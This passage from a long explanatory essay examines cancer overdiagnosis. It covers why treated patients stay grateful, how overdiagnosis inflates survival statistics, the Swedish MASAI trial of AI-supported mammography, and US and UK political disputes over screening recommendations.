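If doctors never see a patient they can identify as overdiagnosed, they might know about overdiagnosis in theory but seldom think of it. The review provides some evidence of this. When researchers mentioned overdiagnosis in their questions, between 57% and 92% of health professionals said they were aware of it. But when researchers in one American study asked 126 primary care clinicians to list the harms of screening themselves, only 28% mentioned overdiagnosis for prostate cancer and 8% for colorectal cancer. These clinicians still rated its harm in prostate screening at an average of 3.48 on a scale from 1 (almost no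 harm) to 4 (very harmful). The comparison between prompted and unprompted answers is rough, because the questions differed between studies and some mixed overdiagnosis with overtreatment.

Doctors' accounts of what they tell patients may also be too favourable. In the surveys that Piessens and colleagues collected, 69% to 83% of clinicians reported discussing overdiagnosis before screening. The review also cites a study in which researchers observed German gynaecologists advising women about mammograms. When the women asked about possible harms, none of the gynaecologists mentioned overdiagnosis.

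### Regret among treated men

Ransohoff and colleagues base their argument on an illustrative case, but surveys can check one of its consequences. If they are right, men treated for prostate cancer should seldom regret the treatment, although many have lasting side effects.

For *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, German researchers surveyed 3,408 men who had their prostates removed at about age 62, an average of 16.5 years before the survey. The researchers used one question from a standard scale to find out whether the men regretted the decision. *Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis*, a Korean paper, summarises an American study by Wallis and colleagues. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* summarises a British study and a Dutch study.

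| Country | Men surveyed | When | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,408, all after surgery | 16.5 years after surgery (average) | 10.9% |
| United States | 2,072, after surgery, radiotherapy or surveillance | 5 years after treatment | 13% |
| United Kingdom | over 17,000, after surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring | 18 months after diagnosis | 20% strong, 43% mild |
| Netherlands | 434, after surgery, radiotherapy or surveillance | 12 months after treatment | 23% strong |

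Other studies found regret in 4% to 31% of men who had surgery. The measures differ too much to conclude from the table that regret fades with time.

Hoffman, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Decision Regret Among Long-Term Survivors of Localized Prostate Cancer*, also found that regret was relatively infrequent. According to Harvard Health's *Study investigates treatment regret among prostate cancer survivors*, they surveyed 934 American men up to 15 years after treatment. About 60% had had low-risk cancer that doctors expected to grow slowly, and 89% had treatment. So regret was relatively uncommon even in a group that probably included many overdiagnosed men.

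Most treated men do not strongly regret their treatment. But "almost no negative feedback" seems too strong, because one in five British patients reports strong regret and only 37% report no regret.

That regret concerns the treatment, however, and a man can wish he had chosen radiotherapy over surgery while remaining glad he had the PSA test. The British paper, *Decision regret in men living with and beyond nonmetastatic prostate cancer*, notes that regret requires people to imagine how things might have gone differently. A man can easily imagine a different treatment, because his doctors probably described several, but he will find it much harder to imagine living with a cancer that nobody had found. So there is some negative feedback, but it may concern the choice of treatment and not the decision to test.

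Some men may have doubts about more than the type of treatment. In a German study, men whose cancer was still confined to the prostate had 1.39 times the odds of regret compared with men whose cancer had spread beyond it. Confined cancers are more likely to be harmless, so this group probably included more overdiagnosed men. But the confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.91, so the difference could be negligible.

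### Why the gratitude survives

Two ideas from psychology might explain why patients with side effects stay grateful. Effort justification is the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. Illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events that depend on chance or nature.

On average, suffering seems to make patients less satisfied with their decision. German men with a low quality of life had 1.69 times the odds of regret of other men, and in the American study the odds were nearly six times as high among men whose side effects were worse than they had expected. If effort justification were the main influence, the men who had suffered most from their treatment should regret it least. These surveys were not designed to test effort justification, however, and it may still operate in some men.

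The evidence for an illusion of control is only suggestive. In *Psychosocial consequences of potential overdiagnosis in prostate cancer*, Danish researchers interviewed men whose doctors were monitoring a cancer that might be harmless. One man ate buckwheat porridge every morning because someone had told him it was good for fighting cancer. The regular checks made the men feel safe and in control, and none of them considered stopping, even though waiting for results made them anxious. But the men also felt powerless. Their sense of control was also partly justified, because doctors can treat a monitored cancer if it starts to grow. The researchers did not test whether the men overestimated their influence over the cancer.

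A simpler explanation is that men already believe in treatment before they are tested. In *Predictors of participation in risk-based prostate cancer screening*, researchers questioned men three months before inviting them to be screened. Of the 1,347 who later took part, 95% were "very sure" or "pretty sure" that active treatment for early prostate cancer extends life, as were 90% of the 568 who declined. A man who already believes this, has the treatment and survives will naturally conclude that the treatment worked.

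Yet 81% of the participants also knew that most men with early prostate cancer will not die of it. A patient's survival is therefore weak evidence that treatment saved him, because he would probably have survived without it. The men had both facts, but a patient has to combine them to see that his recovery proves little, and nothing about recovering encourages him to do so.

Chapple, Ziebland and colleagues (2002), in *Why men with prostate cancer want wider access*, interviewed 52 British men with suspected or confirmed prostate cancer. The men's arguments for wider testing included the belief that early diagnosis would reduce deaths and improve quality of life. Almost all remembered having the PSA test but recalled receiving little information beforehand. The researchers found some of them through support groups and charities, so these men may have been more enthusiastic about testing than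 most.

Nobody has surveyed overdiagnosed people as a group, because nobody can identify them. The Danish interviews come close to such a survey, but some of those men may have had cancers that would eventually have caused harm.

The regret surveys can still put an upper limit on how many overdiagnosed men reported regret. If 30% of the 3,408 German men, or 1,022, were overdiagnosed, at least 649 of them, nearly two-thirds, reported no regret, because only 373 men in the whole survey reported any. The 30% is invented, and the argument fails if the true share was below 10.9%, because every overdiagnosed man could then have reported regret. A man without regret also doesn't necessarily believe that the test saved him.

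### Whether a grateful patient has been harmed

Some people who work in screening reject the whole argument because they doubt that anyone is entitled to call grateful patients harmed. For *Framing overdiagnosis in breast screening*, Parker, Rychetnik and Carter (2015) interviewed 33 influential Australian experts, one of whom said that "harm is a term that's been developed by academics, along academic lines". Piessens and colleagues quote this remark among the views of health professionals, but the speaker was a consumer advocate.

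Some clinicians and other experts also see overdiagnosis as a minor problem or none at all. Some whom Parker and colleagues interviewed thought each overdiagnosed case did little harm, partly because a woman could not know that her own cancer was overdiagnosed. They also considered treatment for small, low-grade cancers fairly benign. Some breast screening experts in the wider review denied that overdiagnosis was a harm, because the programme was meant to find small cancers. One respiratory physician whom Ruparel and colleagues interviewed called overdiagnosis a "fallacy".

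The dispute is about what counts as harm. On a counterfactual account, a test harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. On a subjective account, it harms them only if they believe it made them worse off.

The two accounts differ about the man of 63. If his cancer was harmless, he would have lived just as long without the test and would not have been incontinent, so the counterfactual account implies that the test harmed him. The subjective account implies that it did not, because he thinks the operation was worth it.

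The degree of harm also depends on how much someone lost. *Prostate specific antigen testing* (Budenholzer, 1995) describes a fictional patient, Mark, who is treated early, escapes impotence and incontinence, and dies of a heart attack. His life might have gone the same way if nobody had found his cancer. If so, the counterfactual account implies that he was harmed too, but much less than the man of 63, because he suffered little beyond the ordeal of diagnosis and treatment.

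The subjective account is right that the man of 63 knows better than any epidemiologist how bad his incontinence is, and whether he would accept it in return for his life. But when he says "it was worth it", he is also expressing a belief about what he got in return, and he has no special authority on that. He would presumably refuse to accept incontinence for no benefit, so if the cancer was harmless, the treatment harmed him by his own standards. A subjective account based on what he would think if he knew all the facts would agree with the counterfactual one.

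After hearing about overdiagnosis, a woman in one of the London focus groups said she would still "go the whole hog" with treatment and accept that it might not have been necessary, "because I'm still here". Part of this is reasonable, since she would have to decide without knowing whether her cancer was dangerous, and someone who fears death much more than surgery may sensibly choose treatment. But a sensible choice can still cause harm. Her reason also repeats the survivor's mistake, because if the treatment was unnecessary, she would still be here without it.

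Some professionals argue that an overdiagnosed patient can benefit. In the Australian interviews, experts suggested that a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer has a higher risk of a second one and could take tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, to protect herself. Others value information about one's health for its own sake. Many people seem to agree. In the American telephone survey, 56% of adults said they would want a test for cancers that grow so slowly they would never cause problems.

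Comparing what happened to the woman with what would have happened without the test can account for all of this. If the drug prevents a second cancer that would have made her ill, or if she values the knowledge, those are benefits to her. Whether they outweigh an unnecessary operation depends partly on how well the drug works and partly on what she wants. Her gratitude alone does not settle the question, because her relief at surviving is mostly relief from a fear that the diagnosis caused.

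People also disagree about which alternative to use for the comparison. Some general practitioners and breast screening experts in the review held that the problem is overtreatment, not overdiagnosis. They were in effect comparing surgery with monitoring after the same diagnosis. They are partly right, because most of the physical harm comes from treatment, but they leave out what it is like to live as a cancer patient for years. Monitoring is also harmful compared with never being diagnosed, since the Danish men were anxious before each result and felt powerless in between.

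The counterfactual account is limited because nobody can apply it to a particular patient. A doctor can say that screening has harmed some people in a large group of grateful patients, but she cannot tell the 63-year-old man that he is one of them.

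## How overdiagnosis improves the published figures

A doctor who knows how little one recovery proves might look at statistics instead. The most familiar cancer statistic is five-year survival, the share of diagnosed patients still alive five years after diagnosis. In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, a former mayor of New York then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, used it to attack public health care. He had recovered from prostate cancer, and he said his chance of surviving it was 82% in the United States but only 44% in England. But the psychologist Gigerenzer (2013) points out that the death rate from prostate cancer was about the same in the two countries.

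Giuliani would be wrong about what the two survival figures meant even if both were accurate. PSA testing was much more common in the United States, and a test can raise survival rates substantially without preventing any deaths.

### The survival formula

Suppose that 1,000 people have progressive disease, meaning disease that will cause symptoms or death if nobody treats it. Without screening, doctors diagnose all of them when symptoms appear, and 440 are alive five years later. Now suppose that screening finds the same 1,000 people, does nothing to help them, and also finds 2,000 people who are overdiagnosed. The survival rate is then:

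five-year survival = (survivors among progressive cases + overdiagnosed cases) ÷ (progressive cases + overdiagnosed cases)

Without screening, the survival rate is 440 ÷ 1,000, or 44%. With screening, it is 2,440 ÷ 3,000, or 81%. In both cases, 560 people die. These invented figures are close to Giuliani's, but nobody knows how much of the gap between his was due to overdiagnosis.

Overdiagnosed patients raise the survival rate because they add survivors to the total while the number of deaths stays at 560. With 10,000 overdiagnosed people, survival would reach 95%. A test that prevented 100 of the 560 deaths and overdiagnosed nobody would raise survival only to 54%, so anyone comparing the two tests by survival rate would choose the one that prevented no deaths.

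The formula assumes that every overdiagnosed person lives at least five years after diagnosis. Some will die of other causes sooner, but statisticians often publish relative survival, which largely removes the effect of those deaths by comparing patients with similar people in the general population.

### Lead time and length bias

Survival can also improve without any overdiagnosis, because survival is counted from diagnosis and screening makes the diagnosis earlier. This effect is called lead-time bias. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) describes a group of patients whose cancer causes symptoms at 67 and kills them at 70. Their five-year survival is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60 and the patients still die at 70, five-year survival is 100%, although they live no longer and spend seven more years as cancer patients.

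Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours are easier to catch. Suppose women have a mammogram every two years, and a fast tumour is visible for six months before it causes symptoms while a slow one is visible for four years. Out of 100 tumours of each kind, screening will find all the slow ones but only 25 of the fast ones, and the other 75 will cause symptoms between mammograms.

If 90% of women with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive, regardless of when doctors find the disease, and 80% of the tumours found by screening are slow while all the others are fast, then survival is 80% among women whose cancer was found by screening and 40% among the rest. Early detection appears to double a woman's chance of survival, although in this example it makes no difference to anyone. In their textbook chapter *Screening tests*, Newman and Kohn (2019) compare overdiagnosis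 to an extreme case of length bias, in which the disease would cause no symptoms for the rest of the patient's life.

Stage migration also affects survival figures for each stage of a disease. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with early-stage cancer survive, and 10 of 50 with late-stage cancer. A more sensitive scan then reveals small deposits elsewhere in the body in ten of the early-stage patients, five of whom will survive, and doctors reclassify all ten as late-stage. Early-stage survival rises from 80% to 83% and late-stage survival from 20% to 25%, because the reclassified patients' survival rate of 50% is below the early-stage average but above the late-stage one. The total is still 90 survivors out of 150.

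### Why researchers count deaths in a randomised trial

Disease-specific mortality is the number of deaths from the disease divided by the number of people in the population, diagnosed or not. If the 1,000 people with progressive disease live in a population of 100,000 and 560 of them die of it, mortality is 5.6 per 1,000, with or without screening. The 2,000 overdiagnosed people do not change this figure, because they were already in the denominator and do not die of the disease.

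Lead time doesn't distort mortality in a trial either, because researchers count from the day they assign people to a group. A death at 70 counts the same whether doctors found the cancer at 60 or at 67. Length bias disappears because the researchers count all the deaths in each group, including those from fast tumours that screening missed. They still need to assign people at random, because people who volunteer for screening tend to be healthier and would probably have lower mortality even if the test did nothing.

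The measure still has weaknesses, since somebody must decide what each person died of. According to Newman and Kohn, doctors are more likely to blame an unexplained death on cancer if the patient already had a cancer diagnosis, which makes screening look worse than it is. The opposite error occurs when a false alarm for colon cancer leads to a follow-up examination that perforates a man's bowel, and he eventually dies of the complications. His death does not count as one from colon cancer, even though screening caused it. Researchers could avoid both errors by counting deaths from all causes, but any one cancer accounts for so few of these that even large trials can seldom detect a difference.

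A real reduction in mortality can also mislead people when it is reported only as a relative reduction. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* explains that a 25% reduction in the risk of dying from breast cancer with mammography means one death prevented among 1,000 women. Mortality also measures only the benefit of a test, not how many people had treatment they never needed.

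### Survival and mortality across 20 cancers

In *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?* (2000), Welch, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin compared changes in survival and mortality for the 20 most common types of solid tumour in the United States from 1950 to 1995. Five-year survival rose for all 20, from 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer to 50 for prostate cancer. Death rates fell for 12 of the cancers and rose for the other eight.

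Across cancers, the correlation between changes in survival and changes in mortality was 0.00. If better survival meant fewer deaths, the cancers with the biggest gains in survival should have had the biggest falls in mortality. Changes in survival did correlate with changes in incidence, at 0.49, as one would expect if extra diagnoses were raising the survival rates.

Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, objected that mortality depends both on how many people get a disease and on how well doctors treat it. Between 1975 and 2000, American diagnoses of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, rose from 11 to 20 per 100,000 people a year, and deaths rose from 5.6 to 7.9. If deaths had kept pace with diagnoses, they would have reached 10.2, so treatment may have improved even though more people died. Maruvka and colleagues divided mortality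 by incidence and found that this ratio tended to fall most for the cancers whose survival had risen most, with a correlation of −0.55 in the American data. A re-examination using American and Australian data, also titled *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, likewise found a highly significant correlation once it allowed for growing incidence.

This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes from the 2000 study that treatment had achieved nothing. But dividing deaths by diagnoses makes the result depend on overdiagnosis again. In the invented example, the ratio falls from 0.56 (560 ÷ 1,000) to 0.19 (560 ÷ 3,000), though just as many people die.

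Maruvka and colleagues acknowledge this problem and repeated the analysis using only cancers whose incidence had not risen. The relationship remained in most of their data, so some of the improvement in survival is probably real. But those cancers may still be overdiagnosed, because a falling risk of disease (if fewer people smoke, for example) can offset a rise in unnecessary diagnoses.

Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin themselves regard five-year survival as a valid way to compare treatments in a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to treatments after diagnosis, so any overdiagnosed patients should be spread evenly between the groups.

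### What doctors conclude from the figures

Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 412 American primary care physicians in 2010 and 2011 about two imaginary screening tests for unnamed cancers. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%. The other reduced deaths from the cancer from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. The researchers took both sets of figures from prostate cancer, using American survival rates from before and after PSA testing and mortality rates from the large European trial.

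Of the physicians, 69% would definitely recommend the test with better survival, but only 23% would definitely recommend the test that reduced deaths. The size of the numbers may explain some of this difference, since a gain of 31 percentage points looks far more impressive than four fewer deaths in 10,000. But size cannot explain the physicians' answers to a general question about what proves that a screening test saves lives. For this question, 76% counted better survival as proof, almost as many as the 81% who counted lower mortality in a randomised trial. Nearly half (47%) counted finding more cancers through screening as proof.

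The survey suggests that most of the physicians could see survival figures from a programme that saved no lives and conclude in good faith that it worked. It does not show what they would recommend to a real patient, because the tests were hypothetical and the physicians had no information about harms.

When the researchers added that the first test raised the share of cancers found at stage I from 36% to 54%, 68% of the physicians became more likely to recommend it. Overdiagnosis can produce this change by itself. If doctors find 360 of 1,000 progressive cancers at stage I, adding 390 overdiagnosed stage I cancers raises the share to 54% (750 of 1,390), while the number found at later stages stays at 640.

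Something similar happened in the Mayo Lung Study, a randomised trial that screened male smokers with chest X-rays and sputum tests. Newman and Kohn report that after about 20 years, doctors had diagnosed 29% more lung cancers in the screened group than in the control group. The extra tumours were early-stage and operable, but the screened men had no fewer late-stage cancers or deaths from lung cancer. The number of late-stage cancers per 1,000 people is a much better measure than the share of cancers found early, because overdiagnosis can't reduce that number.

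Wegwarth and colleagues also told the physicians that the second test increased diagnoses from 27 to 46 per 1,000 people over five years. This made 62% of them more likely to recommend the test, and half raised their estimate of how many lives it would save. Yet the 19 extra diagnoses came with only 0.4 fewer deaths. Some of those 19 cancers would have appeared later anyway, but the others would be overdiagnosed.

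Brodersen and colleagues described how rising incidence can also make people feel more at risk, even when the danger has not grown. Newman and Kohn reproduce charts of several cancers in which diagnoses rise steeply while deaths hardly change. If these cancers were really becoming more common, deaths would normally rise too. Better treatment might have exactly offset the increase in deaths, but Newman and Kohn consider overdiagnosis much more likely.

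Campaign groups and commentators rely on survival rates too. Woloshin, who also worked on the survey, told Reuters Health that these rates mislead people about whether screening works. According to the resulting report, Fox News' *Most U.S. doctors baffled by cancer screening stats*, groups that campaign for screening, such as the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen for the Cure, usually favour survival rates, which look more impressive than death rates. Downey (2025), in *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading*, criticises a video in which Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and Emi Gal, an entrepreneur, discuss full-body MRI scans for people without symptoms. They look at a table showing that patients with localised tumours survive far more often than patients whose cancer has spread, and Taleb describes the "payoff" for pancreatic cancer as tenfold.

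But the table compares different patients at different times. Those with localised tumours were diagnosed earlier, are more likely to have slow-growing cancers, and include anyone who was overdiagnosed. The table cannot show how long the patients with advanced cancer would have lived if a scan had found the disease sooner.

### Mammograms read with AI

Better detection technology raises the same problem. In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without artificial intelligence (AI). Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave nearly every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with higher scores.

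*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, 29% more than the 262 found in the control group, with 44% fewer readings. False positives were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 in the control group. The extra detections brought few extra false alarms, but they may include overdiagnosed cancers, which count as correct results.

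The types of cancer give some indication of whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against six in the control group. Of the 23 extra in situ cancers, 12 were high-grade, and so more likely to become invasive, and none were low-grade. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows most slowly. Hernström and colleagues accept that the nine extra in situ cancers of intermediate grade could add to overdiagnosis.

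An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is more confident. It says the additional cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis", because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The inference is weak, because in either case one would expect to find small cancers that have not spread. The extra triple-negative cancers are better evidence of useful detection, though there were only ten.

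Interval cancers provide a stronger test. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, usually because of symptoms. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers they would otherwise have missed, fewer women should develop symptoms before their next mammogram. Finding more harmless cancers cannot have this effect, because those cancers would not have caused symptoms.

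Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed mainly to check that AI did not raise the rate by 20% or more. It showed this, but did not establish that AI lowers the rate.

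| Result | With AI | Without AI | Could overdiagnosis alone explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Yes |
| Share of these below stage 2 | 77% | 70% | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 | No, but chance could |
| Interval cancers over 20 mm | 38 | 48 | No, but chance could |

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening finds. The trial's figures match the number of screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. Overdiagnosed cancers raise sensitivity the same way they raise five-year survival, by adding to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If AI had found its 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78.4%, which is about two-thirds of the reported improvement.

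Another useful figure is the total number of tumours over 20 mm, whether found at screening or between mammograms. Adding the counts from the two papers gives 82 in the AI group and 96 in the control group. A lower total in the AI group would suggest that AI was catching dangerous cancers while they were still small, but a difference of 14 could easily be due to chance.

With 76 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer afterwards, the AI group had about 65 more diagnoses overall. Some of these cancers would have been found later without AI-supported screening, and others may be overdiagnosed. The trial cannot yet separate the two. Longer follow-up could help, as it did in Malmö, but only if women in the control group do not have AI-supported screening in the meantime.

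The interval-cancer results do not show that AI improved outcomes for breast cancer patients, although Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported them as the first evidence that it had. The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the paper does not report whether fewer women died. Even a clear fall in interval cancers would show only that AI had led to earlier diagnosis of cancers that mattered, since treatment might have cured some of these women even after a later diagnosis.

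The difference in cancer detection between screening with and without AI grew as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the detection rates among the first 80,033 women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rates for the whole trial were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to use the program, and perhaps came to trust it more because of "reinforcing feedback" when they examined the women they had called back. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the radiologists' trust would have grown with every cancer a biopsy confirmed, including any that would never have caused harm.

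## How gratitude reaches the public and policy

Doctors can look up how many deaths a screening test prevents, but most other people judge the test by the stories they hear. Even when nobody exaggerates, those stories are unrepresentative, because some of the people who could give a different account have died and others do not know they were overdiagnosed.

### Who can speak

The table sets out what six men, or their families, could honestly tell a journalist about PSA testing.

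| What happened to him | What he or his family would say | Effect on support for screening |
|---|---|---|
| Early treatment prevented his death | The test saved him | Raises it |
| Later treatment would have worked as well | The test saved him | Raises it |
| His cancer was harmless, and a surgeon removed it | The test saved him | Raises it |
| He died although the test found his cancer early | The test should have come sooner, if they say anything | Little, or raises it |
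| He had no test, and doctors found his cancer late | A test would have saved him | Raises it |
| He had no test, and has a harmless cancer | Nothing, because he does not know | None |

The first three give the same account, though only the first is right. The sixth man is easy to forget, but many men are like him. *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026), a review by the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, reports that about 29% of men in their sixties and almost half of men over 80 have undiagnosed prostate cancer. Many of them will die of something else without ever having symptoms. These men are better off untested and could give the strongest testimony against the test, but only testing can identify them.

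The fifth man, whose cancer doctors found late, also supports screening, and his story may be the most moving. Like the survivor, he is making a claim about what would have happened otherwise. In the large European trial, inviting men to screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer by 13%. At that rate, if 100 men die of prostate cancer where there is no screening, invitations would have prevented about 13 of those deaths. If all 100 families believe that a programme would have saved their relative, about one in eight is right. The share would be higher among men who were certain to attend, because the trial's figure includes men who ignored the invitation. But no family can find out whether it is one of the 13. *Did mammography save her life?*, an article from Canada's Healthy Debate, makes the same point about women who die of breast cancer without having been screened.

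The public therefore hears calls for more screening from survivors in countries with a screening programme, and from patients diagnosed late and bereaved families in countries without one.

A man left incontinent by prostate cancer treatment can describe that harm even if he doesn't know whether the treatment was necessary. When the UK NSC consulted the public on prostate screening, several supporters of its cautious advice described harm that they or their relatives had suffered from PSA tests, biopsies or treatment. Far more respondents said that an early diagnosis had saved them.

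The number of people who might credit screening with saving their lives has also grown. Medical Xpress reports that cancer survivors rose from 1.5% of the American population in 1971 to 4% in 2007, and that about 2.5 million of them had had breast cancer. Overdiagnosis can explain only part of this increase, because treatment also improved and the population aged. Welch and Frankel thought that perhaps the most persuasive messages in favour of mammography come from women who say the test saved their lives.

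### Celebrities and social media

News about a famous patient can change how many people have a test. In the United States, more people had colonoscopies after the television presenter Katie Couric had one on air in 2000. In Australia, mammogram bookings jumped in 2005 after the singer Kylie Minogue announced she had breast cancer.

Neither Couric nor Minogue was thanking a screening programme. Couric's husband had died of colon cancer at 42, and Minogue was diagnosed with breast cancer at 36, well below the age at which Australia invited women for mammograms. Fear and sympathy can evidently raise demand for testing without a grateful survivor, so a surge after a celebrity's announcement is not by itself evidence for the popularity paradox.

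The case of David Cameron, the former prime minister, fits the paradox better because he had no symptoms when doctors found his prostate cancer. After the UK NSC decided against wider screening in 2026, he argued from his own recovery that screening is essential because it catches cancers when they can be "more effectively and successfully treated, like with me" (Quinn, *Prostate cancer screening rationed as David Cameron slams health bosses*). Early detection may have helped him, but his good health doesn't prove that it did.

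The committee complained that the media had focused almost exclusively on men whose cancers were found by a screening test. It found these men's support for screening understandable, but said a programme has to be judged by its effect on everyone invited.

Social media have given such stories another outlet, and *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) examines these posts. A man can announce on the day of his diagnosis that a scan has caught his cancer early. If he then has the cancer removed, no later post can show that it would never have harmed him.

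### Two American recommendations

In the United States, politicians have twice backed screening against the advice of an expert panel. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of independent experts, grades the evidence for tests and other preventive care. In November 2009 it stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties and left the decision to each woman and her doctor. Radiologists and cancer charities objected strongly. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, told women to keep doing what they had been doing. Congress then added a clause to the Affordable Care Act of 2010 requiring insurers to disregard the new advice when deciding which mammograms to cover.

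In 2012 the Task Force advised against PSA screening for men of any age, and this time urologists led the protest. Members of Congress introduced the USPSTF Transparency and Accountability Act, which would have given specialists and other interested groups more say in the panel's work. They reintroduced it in later sessions, but it did not become law. In 2018 the Task Force softened its advice. It now leaves the decision to men aged 55 to 69 and their doctors, but still advises against routine testing from the age of 70.

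Survivors campaigned in both disputes, but so did doctors who perform the tests and treat the cancers they find. The panel's critics also had a respectable scientific case in 2009, since mammography does prevent some deaths among women in their forties. The two episodes show that elected politicians will overrule experts to protect a popular test, but not how much of its popularity came from people who believed it had saved them.

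### The British prostate decision

The recent British dispute is more informative because the committee counted its critics and published their arguments. It rejected a national programme in 2020. In 2022 it received six requests to reconsider, some of which asked for screening of men at higher risk, and it commissioned researchers in Sheffield to model the likely benefits and harms.

In November 2025 the UK NSC (2025) opened a public consultation on its draft advice. The draft rejected screening for all men, for Black men as a group and for men with a family history of cancer. It supported PSA tests every two years, from age 45 to 61, only for men with harmful variants of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene. The committee received 974 responses in 12 weeks.

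| Who responded | Against the draft | For it | Mixed or no direct view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 796 | 23 | 76 |
| Organisations | 19 | 8 | 12 |
| Individual clinicians, academics and others | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 834 | 41 | 99 |

The committee counted the Association of Directors of Public Health (ADPH) among the opponents, but the ADPH (2026) describes its own response as supportive, so at least one of these entries looks wrong. This hardly changes the pattern, in which members of the public opposed the draft by about 35 to one and individual professionals by only about two to one.

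The responses can't be read as an opinion poll, because people chose whether to respond and the committee had emailed 266 individuals who had already signed up for news about its work on prostate cancer. Several hundred responses came from people who had had the disease or had a relative or friend with it. Many believed that early diagnosis had saved their lives, and some argued that surviving was worth the side effects. Raffle and Gray had predicted this kind of testimony, and here respondents were giving it to the people who write the policy.

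Charities and medical bodies were on both sides. Prostate Cancer UK, a large charity, supported the draft, as did Cancer Research UK and the Royal College of General Practitioners. The opponents included another charity, Prostate Cancer Research, the British Association of Urological Surgeons, the drug company Bayer and a kiltmaking firm.

After the consultation, the UK NSC (2026) narrowed its advice in March 2026. It dropped men with BRCA1 variants, because geneticists had advised that their risk was not high enough, and limited the BRCA2 group to men with a family history of certain cancers. It held that screening all men would probably do more harm than good, and thought the evidence for Black men was too weak to tell. In its model, half of the cancers that screening found in men aged 60 were overdiagnosed.

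Most of the campaigners' reasons for rejecting the final advice were not about gratitude. The charity Prostate Cancer Research objected in its *Screening Update* that the decision left out most men at higher risk and "does not reflect the current evidence base or advances in diagnostic pathways". It had responded to the earlier draft in *The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) decision falls short*, warning that "every year of delay means more men being diagnosed late, more avoidable deaths". Frank Chinegwundoh, a consultant urologist, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to final recommendation from the UK National Screening Committee* that men could decide for themselves whether the benefits outweighed a small risk of harm.

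The argument about newer methods is the most serious, because overtreatment would fall if doctors could leave harmless cancers alone. A high PSA reading used to lead straight to a biopsy, but an MRI scan now comes first and spares some men the procedure. The committee replied that its model already included the scan and that many respondents had missed this. The model also used recent NHS results, which reflect robotic surgery, and still predicted substantial overdiagnosis. Cameron had also mentioned newer treatments that target only part of the prostate, but the committee answered that there was not yet enough evidence that they work.

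Prostate Cancer UK called the final advice a step backwards. In LBC's *Health chiefs reject calls for mass prostate cancer screening for all men*, the charity's strategy director, Chiara De Biase, said that without a screening programme the country loses more than 12,000 men a year to the disease. She conceded that the evidence so far does not establish a net benefit from screening every man at risk. Most of those deaths would still happen with a programme. If screening prevented 13% of them, it would save about 1,560 men a year once it had taken full effect. The real number could be smaller, because many British men already have PSA tests. That would still be many lives, and it is a fair reason to want a better test soon.

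The government accepted the advice in June 2026 and expects to start the small programme in England in 2027, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026). Ministers also gave £20 million to TRANSFORM, a large trial of screening methods, so that it could test many more Black men. Clarke's article on the funding was headlined *All black men aged 45-74 to be offered screening for prostate cancer*, but Clarke explained in the text that the tests would take place within the trial, and only if its first stage succeeded. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said the subject was personal for him because two of his brothers were living with the disease.

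The 834 objections did not persuade the committee. Its chairman, Sir Mike Richards, said that it understood the public and political support for wider screening but needed evidence first. The objections may have had some influence on ministers. If so, they mainly helped secure a bigger trial, which the committee's uncertainty about Black men would have justified anyway. The UK NSC (2026) is keeping its model open for three more years, but only to peer-reviewed evidence, so more personal stories would not change its results.

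The campaign has continued. In October, Prostate Cancer Research's *Prostate cancer debate puts pressure on Government to set out next steps* (2026) reported new demands on ministers. In November, Prostate Cancer Research (2026) announced that Lammy had become an ambassador for the charity and backed wider targeted screening for men at high risk.

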